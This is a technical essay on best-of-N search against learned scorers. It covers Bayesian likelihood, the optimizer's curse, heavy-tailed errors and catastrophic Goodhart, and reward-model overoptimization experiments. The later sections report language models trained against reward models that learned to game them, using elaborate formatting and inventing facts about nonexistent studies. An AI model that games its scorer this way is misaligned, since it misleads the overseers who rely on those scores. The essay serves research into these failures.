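# Best-of-N and search over hypotheses against a learned likelihood scorer

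## Generating many theories and keeping the best-rated

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better results from a system that can produce different answers to the same question. The system generates N candidates independently, a second procedure scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The candidates may be replies to a user, computer programs, molecules or scientific theories. Best-of-N belongs to a wider family of methods, often called generate-and-test search, in which one procedure proposes candidates and their scores determine which are kept.

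A generator produces the candidate theories, often a language model that answers the same prompt repeatedly with some randomness. The scorer rates each candidate. A selection rule then uses the ratings to decide what happens to the candidates. It might keep the top one, pass the top ten to a person, or discard everything below a threshold. Some systems repeat the process, using the surviving candidates to generate new ones.

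This method is attractive because judging a theory is often easier than inventing one, and the generator's bad theories do little damage if the scorer rates them low. But a trained scorer also makes mistakes, so a theory can get the top rating either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it.

### Three theories of a coin

Probability theory supplies the standard way to score a theory. Suppose a woman finds a coin and considers three theories: it is fair, it lands heads 70 percent of the time, or it lands heads 90 percent of the time. Most coins are fair, so before tossing it she gives the first theory a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. These starting probabilities are called priors. She then tosses the coin ten times and gets eight heads and two tails in a particular order.

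The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gives to the data she observed. For the fair coin, that is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. For the second theory, it is 0.7 to the eighth power times 0.3 squared, about five times as much. All the likelihoods are tiny because any exact sequence of ten tosses is improbable, and only the ratios between them matter. The posterior is the probability of a theory given the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so she multiplies the two for each theory and rescales the results to add up to one.

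| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time | 0.90 | 0.00098 | 0.00088 | 0.65 |
| Heads 70% of the time | 0.05 | 0.00519 | 0.00026 | 0.19 |
| Heads 90% of the time | 0.05 | 0.00430 | 0.00022 | 0.16 |

The winner depends on the score, since the 70 percent theory has the highest likelihood but the fair coin has the highest posterior, by a comfortable margin. She could also decline to pick a winner. To bet on the next toss, she can average the three theories' predictions, weighting each by its posterior. This average, which statisticians call the posterior predictive, is a 60 percent chance of heads, a figure that none of the three theories gives. Keeping only the best-rated theory discards the information needed to compute it.

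For scientific theories, the prior usually favours shorter ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A longer theory therefore has to double the likelihood for each extra bit to match the posterior probability of a shorter one.

### Where the score comes from

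The coin likelihoods can be calculated exactly. The same is true for any theory written as a program that assigns probabilities to data, since running the program gives the likelihood. An exact likelihood can still mislead a researcher, because the theory may fit chance features of ten particular tosses.

A learned estimate of a likelihood or posterior comes from a neural network that takes in the theory and the data and outputs a number meant to approximate the result of the full calculation. There is a correct answer, given the prior and the data, and the estimate may be wrong. In the coin example, the likelihoods of the second and third theories are so close that overestimating the third by 21 percent would put it at the top of the likelihood ranking.

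Another kind of learned scorer, called a reward model, estimates human preference. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns to predict which one they will prefer. A correct score is harder to define here. The rating is supposed to track what a candidate is worth, but it is learned from what people said they liked, so it can be wrong even when it predicts the raters perfectly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to training on such feedback, which is that it rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators. Many of the published experiments on hard selection use reward models, so applying their results to probability estimates takes some care.

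One reason to accept an estimate, even though an exact score is possible in principle, is that many theories exist only in words. For example, "The drug slows the disease by reducing inflammation" doesn't give a probability for a given patient's blood test until somebody fills in many missing details.

The other reason is the amount of computation required. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of wet grass. It may be easy to work out how probable wet grass is when it rains. But working out how probable rain is when the grass is wet means summing over every other kind of weather that could explain it, along with unmentioned causes such as a sprinkler. Each unmentioned yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so thirty such facts produce more than a billion. Older sampling methods can approximate these sums when a question arrives, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too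 slow and often inaccurate. They would train a network to approximate the answer directly, which moves most of the computation into training.

Summing over the theories is just as infeasible, since nobody can list them all. In an earlier essay, *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed using a network that samples theories one at a time instead of listing them. Such a network is a generator in the sense above.

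The errors of a learned estimate may also be systematic. In the 2025 design, the network itself supplies the likelihoods used to weigh theories, and its designers expect it to underestimate any theory whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. For example, they expect it to rate quantum physics below the cruder rules of chemistry for large molecules. They consider this broadly reasonable, and for practical prediction it probably is. But it means the score reflects both how true a theory is and how easily the network can reason from it, without separating the two.

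Whether one can skip the estimate and test every candidate depends heavily on the field, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, a check takes almost no time or money, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. A learned scorer is therefore most tempting where real tests are slowest and most expensive, but its mistakes will also take longest to surface there.

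### Ways of searching, and how far they go

In best-of-N the scorer sees only finished candidates, and no candidate depends on the rating of another. Other methods bring the scorer in earlier:

- Beam search builds candidates piece by piece and, at every step, keeps only the few best-rated fragments.
- Tree search explores alternative continuations as branches and spends more effort on the branches that have rated well so far, as the Go program AlphaGo did.
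- Evolutionary refinement takes whole candidates with high ratings, alters or combines them, rates the offspring and repeats.

These methods use the ratings to guide what they propose next, so the same number of scorer calls can take the search further from anything the generator would have produced alone.

Researchers measure how much further with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they divide how often the whole process, including selection, returns it by how often the generator alone would produce it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of the whole process, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if selection changes nothing. If selection always returned one particular theory that the generator produces once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

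In the coin example, suppose a generator proposes the three theories equally often and the scorer is the exact likelihood. A single draw returns the 70 percent theory a third of the time. Best-of-2 returns it five times in nine, at a KL divergence of 0.16 nats. Best-of-10 returns it 98 percent of the time, at 1.01 nats. The divergence can't exceed 1.10 nats, the natural logarithm of three, however large N is. Real generators have vastly more than three possible outputs, so their limit is far higher. KL divergence measures only how far a search has moved from the generator's distribution, so a move of five nats could be towards excellent theories or towards nonsense.

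### Search in code and search in weights

In the examples so far, a person wrote the search procedure. A search can also arise inside a trained network without anyone putting it there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how training might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks among them by some objective. It is an open question what that objective would be.

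*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that small networks trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, plan internally, although their training method includes no explicit planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network in enough detail to guide changes to its weights that extended its plans and let it solve a level. Sokoban is much simpler than scientific theorizing, but finding the planning still took dedicated research.

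This worry shapes the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and estimate how probable statements about it are, without pursuing goals. Its developer is LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 and that plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. An estimator of probabilities cannot come up with theories by itself, so the design adds a generator. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, and that the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided the estimator evaluates them before they are used. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that whatever agency the system needs should be in code that people can audit, not hidden in the network that estimates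 probabilities. An engineer can read a search procedure, see what it maximizes, cap the number of candidates and log every choice, but no one can yet do that reliably when the search happens inside a network's billions of weights. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues make this a formal requirement on every selection step outside the estimator. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a separate proposal described as complementary to the Scientist AI, summarizes the requirement as criteria written down in advance and open to audit.

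An auditor can fully understand code that draws ten thousand theories and returns the one with the highest estimated posterior, and still not know whether that theory is any good. That depends on how accurate the estimator is on the highest-rated of ten thousand theories, and perhaps nobody has tested it there.

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a really good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the space of theories to a mountain range explored with only an altimeter, where the explorer can't be sure of having found the highest peak without visiting every spot. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, about an automated research system that is separate from LawZero's despite the similar name, reports that the system produced better papers when its experimental search had more computing power, and suggests a scaling law for scientific quality.

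Yet in the same 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that optimizing plans against an overconfident learned model can turn up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose using a model that represents its own uncertainty. It is less clear whether that is enough when the search is for theories rather than plans.

Both observations could hold for one system at different sizes of search. The important question is whether the chosen theory's actual quality keeps rising, levels off or starts to fall as N grows from ten to a thousand to a million. We can't tell from the scores alone, because adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it, whether or not the theories are getting better.

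## Why the top-rated candidate is overrated

Suppose a scorer is unbiased, so that whatever a candidate is worth, the scorer rates it too high as often as too low, and by as much. The top-rated candidate's score will still be too high on average, because a candidate reaches the top of a long list partly by being good and partly by being rated too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*, written for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and rank them. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

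The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst finds the best option 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. This effect does little to help a long search, because the best few candidates tend to be more closely matched when there are more candidates. Among the top few of 10,000 theories, the scorer's errors may largely determine which one is chosen.

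### Normal errors

To put numbers on a search of any size, write V for a candidate's true score, X for the scorer's error and S = V + X for the proxy score. Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, so that zero is the worth of the generator's average candidate. The expected true score of a candidate with proxy score s is then

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

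The fraction is the share of the spread in ratings that comes from real differences between candidates. If the errors vary as much as the true scores, half of any high rating is error, on average. The formula also holds for the winner, because once its proxy score is known, beating the others adds no information about its true score.

If both variances equal 1, the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so at N = 100 the winner's expected proxy score is √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Its expected true score is half that, about 1.77. At N = 10,000, the winner's expected proxy score is about 5.45 and its expected true score is about 2.72.

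The overstatement has therefore grown from 1.77 to 2.72. If the scores are natural logarithms of posterior probabilities, the scorer overstates the winner's posterior by a factor of about 6 at N = 100 and about 15 at N = 10,000. But the winner at N = 10,000 is also a better theory than the winner at N = 100, and the scorer's errors never make further search counterproductive. A perfect scorer would have found candidates worth 2.51 and 3.85, so the errors reduce the winner's true value by 29 percent at either size.

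Searching over more candidates has diminishing returns. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to limit what any selection rule could achieve. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raised the winner's true score by 0.95. Another hundredfold increase, to a million, would add about 0.7.

In this model, multiplying every rating by the fraction in the formula removes the overstatement. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment of this sort. The ranking stays the same because every rating shrinks by the same factor, so the searcher still chooses the same theory but has a more accurate estimate of how good it is.

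Hu and Tang (2026) tested the normal-error formula on real selections in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and compared each version's score on a small set of test questions with its accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 16 test questions, the best-scoring version's real advantage over the average version was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The formula predicted this ratio to within 6.4 percentage points on average, over test sets of 8 to 256 questions. It overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were disastrous.

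Those errors came from testing on too few questions, so they were almost purely random. A trained network's errors are less random. Some are common to all the candidates and don't affect the choice. For example, a network that overrates every theory in chemistry by the same amount will still rank the chemistry theories correctly. Errors that differ from one candidate to the next do distort the choice, and training a second network on fresh data to re-rate the winner may not reveal them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys studies that use a fitted model both to choose a policy and to estimate its gain. It finds that accuracy, stability, calibration and an evaluation model trained on held-out data are all insufficient to rule out spurious gains.

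### Rare gross errors

Suppose the scorer is well behaved on 999 candidates in 1,000, but the remaining one is spurious and outscores every sound candidate, perhaps because its wording triggers a fault in the network. The winner is then sound only if all N candidates are, which has probability 0.999^N. It is therefore spurious with probability 1 − 0.999^N, or 1 − (1 − ε)^N for a general error rate ε.

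The table adds this fault to the normal errors of the previous example, on the assumption that a spurious candidate is worth zero on average, the same as a random draw from the generator.

| N | Winner's true score, normal errors only | Chance that the winner is spurious | Winner's true score, both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
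| 10,000 | 2.72 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

The last column rises to a peak of about 1.6 near N = 140 and then falls back to zero, while the top-rated candidate's proxy score keeps rising throughout.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this. A researcher who checks the scorer on 100 random candidates has a 90 percent chance of seeing no spurious ones, and even if one turns up, it barely changes the average accuracy. Selection, however, favors the candidates with the highest ratings. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of ratings.

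They also prove a general version of the formula. Suppose candidates at each rank have the same average true score under two scorers, except within the top fraction δ of ratings. The expected true scores of the two winners then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true scores. A fault confined to the top thousandth therefore has little effect until N is in the hundreds, but beyond that it can decide the outcome. So a scorer's good record in searches of 100 candidates is weak evidence that it will do well in searches of 10,000.

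### Heavy-tailed errors

The spurious candidates above were a separate population, but a smooth distribution of errors can have the same effect if the chance of an error falls slowly enough as its size increases. A normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations about once in 30,000 draws, and eight standard deviations less than once in a million billion. If the errors instead follow a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error exceeds 4 once in 64 draws and 8 once in 512. Under this law, doubling the threshold always makes errors above it only eight times rarer.

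Suppose a candidate has a rating of 20. If true scores and errors are both normal with variance 1, the most likely explanation by far is a true score near 10 and an error near 10, because either one reaching 20 alone is much less probable. If the error instead follows the power law, an error of 20 happens once in 8,000 draws, and a true score of 10 is much rarer than that. The most likely explanation is then an ordinary candidate with a very large error.

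Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Their theorem on selection needs slightly more than that:

- The error X and the true score V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. For large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x, so a large total nearly always comes from one large error.
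- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true score of candidates rated above a threshold t approaches the plain average of V as t goes to infinity, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof relies mainly on a heavy tail being nearly flat far out. Reaching a threshold of 1,000 takes an error of 1,000 if the candidate is worth 0 and 997 if it is worth 3, and these errors are almost equally probable. Passing the threshold is therefore little evidence that a candidate is good. The rest of the proof shows that candidates with extreme true scores are too rare to matter.

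The result reverses when the tail of the error distribution is light enough that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. If the true score V is independent of the error X and has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected true score of the selected candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

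Exponential tails fall between the two cases, because each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor however large the error already is. Gui and colleagues show how this affects best-of-N when true scores have a maximum. With normal errors, the winner's true score approaches that maximum. With exponential-type (Laplace) errors it levels off somewhere above average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found much the same pattern by a different route, and they derive a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If the proxy and true score have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but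 even 0.99 is far higher than most learned scorers could achieve.

These results all describe the limit of large N, and a search may stop long before it. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's true score rose and then fell. With 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A heavy tail may never matter in practice if its effect appears only at enormous N.

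The evidence on real reward models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of the language model Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the ratings looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because each rating combines true score and error. Yet in published experiments, hard selection on reward models has made true scores fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent.

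### Errors that depend on the true score

Independence means that the scorer's errors vary as much for good candidates as for bad ones. This seems doubtful for theories, because sound theories probably resemble one another and the scorer's training data more than unsound ones do.

Even normally distributed errors can ruin the search if their standard deviation varies with the true score. Gui and colleagues prove that, in this case, the winner's true score approaches the value with the most variable errors as N grows. If the scorer's errors vary most for bad theories, picking the top-rated candidate from a large enough pool yields a bad theory, and does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations, increasing N lowered the winner's true score even though the scorer's rank accuracy was 83 percent.

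Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, get a usable formula by sorting answers into right and wrong. Suppose that the ratings of right answers are normal with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with a lower mean m₂ but a larger standard deviation s₂. Small searches favour the right answers because of their higher mean. Large searches favour the wrong ones, because the maximum of many draws depends mostly on the spread. The best-rated wrong answer catches up with the best-rated right answer at roughly

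N* = exp[(m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²)].

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, N* is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, N* drops to about 7. Yano and colleagues found this worrying combination, a higher mean for right answers and a wider spread for wrong ones, in many of the real reward-model ratings they examined.

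Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a small flaw in the scorer is enough. True scores are standard normal, and the scorer is perfect except on candidates with true scores between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with variance 4. This scorer is unbiased at every level of true score, and its errors have light tails. But large errors on mediocre candidates are far more common than candidates that deserve large scores, so mediocre candidates fill the top of the list. The paper gives the limit of the winner's true score as 0. The limit is actually 1, because normal errors still favour the best of the mediocre candidates, but the argument still holds because further search cannot raise the winner's true score past 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors average zero at every level of true score and the expected true score of the selected candidates falls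 without limit.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting by a proxy or acting on it can break the proxy's connection with the goal.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. They illustrate this with the normal-error model above and consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Independent heavy-tailed errors also fit the definition, but their consequences are much worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. That is fair for normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors, Bayes' rule would lead the searcher to distrust the highest ratings only if the searcher knew the shape of the tail.

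The extremal form arises when candidates with extreme ratings are of a different kind from those used to check the scorer. The scorer may be a simplification that is accurate for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the rating and what it is meant to measure may change at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure. Scorers that are most erratic when rating bad theories come closest to this form.

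Rare gross errors could be either noise or extremal failures. If the scorer misreads one theory in 1,000 at random, the errors are noise, and a large enough random sample will show how often they happen. If the spurious theories are of a kind missing from the scorer's training and test data, the failure is extremal, and the sample may contain no examples of it. The formula 1 − (1 − ε)^N applies in both cases, but the researcher has a good way to estimate ε only in the first.

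The causal form requires an intervention, as when a teacher changes the grades and breaks the connection between grades and learning. Best-of-N doesn't alter its candidates, so it can't do this, but a search that edits them can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. When best-of-N picks long answers, the result looks much like the regressional form. An evolutionary search might also pad its answers, which adds length but no information.

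In the adversarial form, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The models above don't cover this case, because they treat the scorer's errors as fixed features of the candidates the generator produces. An adversary would seek out those errors. If it raised the share of spurious candidates from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a search of only ten candidates would pick a spurious one 65 percent of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out because its models were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold once models were capable enough.

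*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that its regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Goodhart's formulation concerned statistical regularities that collapse under pressure. When errors are normally distributed, the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse, and the top-rated candidate is only less good than it looks.

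### How far best-of-N moves the output

The KL divergence of best-of-N from its generator has a simple formula. Give each candidate a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the generator's output that the scorer rates below it. For a single random candidate, all ranks are equally likely. The winner of N has a rank below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, so the density of the winner's rank is N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners, or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, which gives

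KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is 5.91 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.00 nats for N = 60,000, so sixty times as many candidates increase it by only about four nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which fails when the generator repeats itself. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. For the three coin theories proposed equally often, the formula gives 0.19 nats at N = 2 and 1.40 at N = 10, against true values of 0.16 and 1.01. The formula is close when repeats are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, it overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for N = 1,000 and a δ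 of one in 100 million. A generator that writes page-long theories may well keep probabilities that low, but one that keeps returning to the same few ideas will not.

Much can go wrong even when the divergence is small. Language models are often trained to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some trained model achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. It does this by producing outputs with extremely high rewards slightly more often. For example, suppose the original model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the share of outputs with rewards above 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds more than 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of only about 0.02 nats.

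Best-of-N can't make such a targeted change because it relies on an extreme output being sampled by chance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy tails, which excludes power laws, the winner's expected reward grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. This limits how much the proxy score can grow, but the true score can still fall back to average under tails of that class.

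With normal errors, the divergence is a good predictor of the winner's expected true score. When both variances equal 1, that score is slightly less than the square root of the divergence (1.77 against 1.90 at N = 100, and 2.72 against 2.87 at N = 10,000). If a real scorer's errors were normal and independent, a plot of true score against the square root of the divergence would be nearly straight, with no peak.

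## How far a reward model can be optimized

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) plots the true score of best-of-N winners against the square root of the KL divergence for a range of reward models. As the divergence increases, the true score rises, levels off and then falls.

Such a plot needs true scores for a huge number of answers, and asking people for them would have cost too much. Gao and his co-authors instead used a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had already trained. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They trained scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then generated candidate answers, each scorer picked one, and the gold model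 rated it.

### A curve with a peak

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score of the generator's average answer to zero. For best-of-N, the winner's average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β.

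Doubling the distance quadruples the divergence, which takes an enormous increase in N. Suppose a scorer's curve peaks at N = 1,000. By this formula, the winner at N = 60,000 still has 91 percent of the peak gain, and it doesn't fall to the level of an average answer until N reaches about 50 billion. Going somewhat past the peak with best-of-N therefore mostly wastes computing power, although the proxy score becomes increasingly misleading.

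Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The smooth curve is an average over many questions, one of which was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter scorer, the top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a tornado, with almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a negative gold score. At N = 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

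Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using the forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises faster than α, which they attribute to ordinary noise, the regressional form. They attribute most of β to the extremal form, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. That is plausible, but the curve would also bend if the scorer's errors varied more among bad answers than good ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

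### What moves the peak

Larger scorers withstood more selection. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the scorer's parameter count, and β fell as the scorer grew. A researcher could therefore estimate the peak for a large scorer from experiments on small ones.

More training data helped too, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, scorers of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Guessing scores 0.693 on the measure of test error used. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training on them four times gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 gave 0.655.

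Gao and colleagues suspected that two scorers with the same test error would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for it. This would be useful, because test error is easy to measure. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that more accurate judges can give worse results. They used language models to judge pairs of stories and trained other language models to write stories the judges would favour. A gold model with 32 billion parameters supplied the true scores. A judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of test pairs trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3 percent. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict, yet they trained worse writers in seven of eight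 comparisons.

These judges were used to train a generator, but best-of-N calls for similar caution. Yano and colleagues show that going from one candidate to two raises the chance of a right answer exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. A pairwise accuracy test measures nearly the same thing, so it is a poor guide to a search over thousands of candidates.

Generator size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter generator gave better answers than the 1.2-billion one to begin with, and best-of-N improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, and some later evidence suggests that larger generators peak earlier. Using judges that reasoned before judging, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter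 generator peaked around training step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller generators were still near their best when training ended.

### Selecting outputs and training the generator

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more common. For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

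The formula's slope is α − β − β log d, so its value peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning moves the generator much further than best-of-N does for the same gain. The divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, while in these experiments the divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference between the methods. Changes to a generator that are unrelated to the score also add to the divergence, so ten nats of divergence from training and ten nats from selection are not comparable amounts of optimization. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the divergence. Reinforcement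 learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then reaches a somewhat higher gold score than best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also estimate that splitting the training into k rounds, with fresh labels and a retrained scorer for each round, raises the final gold score by βd log k if the coefficients stay the same and the distances of successive rounds add up.

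Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared best-of-N selection, with N up to 256, to 600 steps of reinforcement learning, using the same scorers for both. Their gold score was the average of two large reward models. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling, in one run at around step 370. They attribute this to the divergence penalty, and in an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score declined slightly. This fits the early-stopping interpretation, since a penalty that holds the generator near the peak would make the gold score level off.

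A weaker penalty can improve results, however. When Raychev and colleagues reduced theirs by a factor of 50, the best gold Elo rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Their runs had probably not reached the point where further optimization does harm.

The generators that Wang and colleagues trained also learned tricks that did not appear under best-of-N selection. With one scorer, elaborate formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unmatched proxy gain after reinforcement learning, while best-of-N showed no such effect. That scorer also gave higher ratings to confident detail. One of the two generators invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 83 percent of test questions before training and 97 percent afterwards, and the other went from 95 to 100 percent.

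The fall in true score is still easy to produce in recent systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on medical questions with rewards based on a written checklist. On a harder set of questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

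Quality can also fall without a separate scorer. Direct preference optimization and related methods train the generator directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d like the best-of-N formula, so the exact shape of these curves probably shouldn't be relied on much.

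### How much search the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that if the scorer learns from M comparisons and the search may move K nats from the generator, the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). Once K passes roughly log M, a longer search doesn't help without more comparisons.

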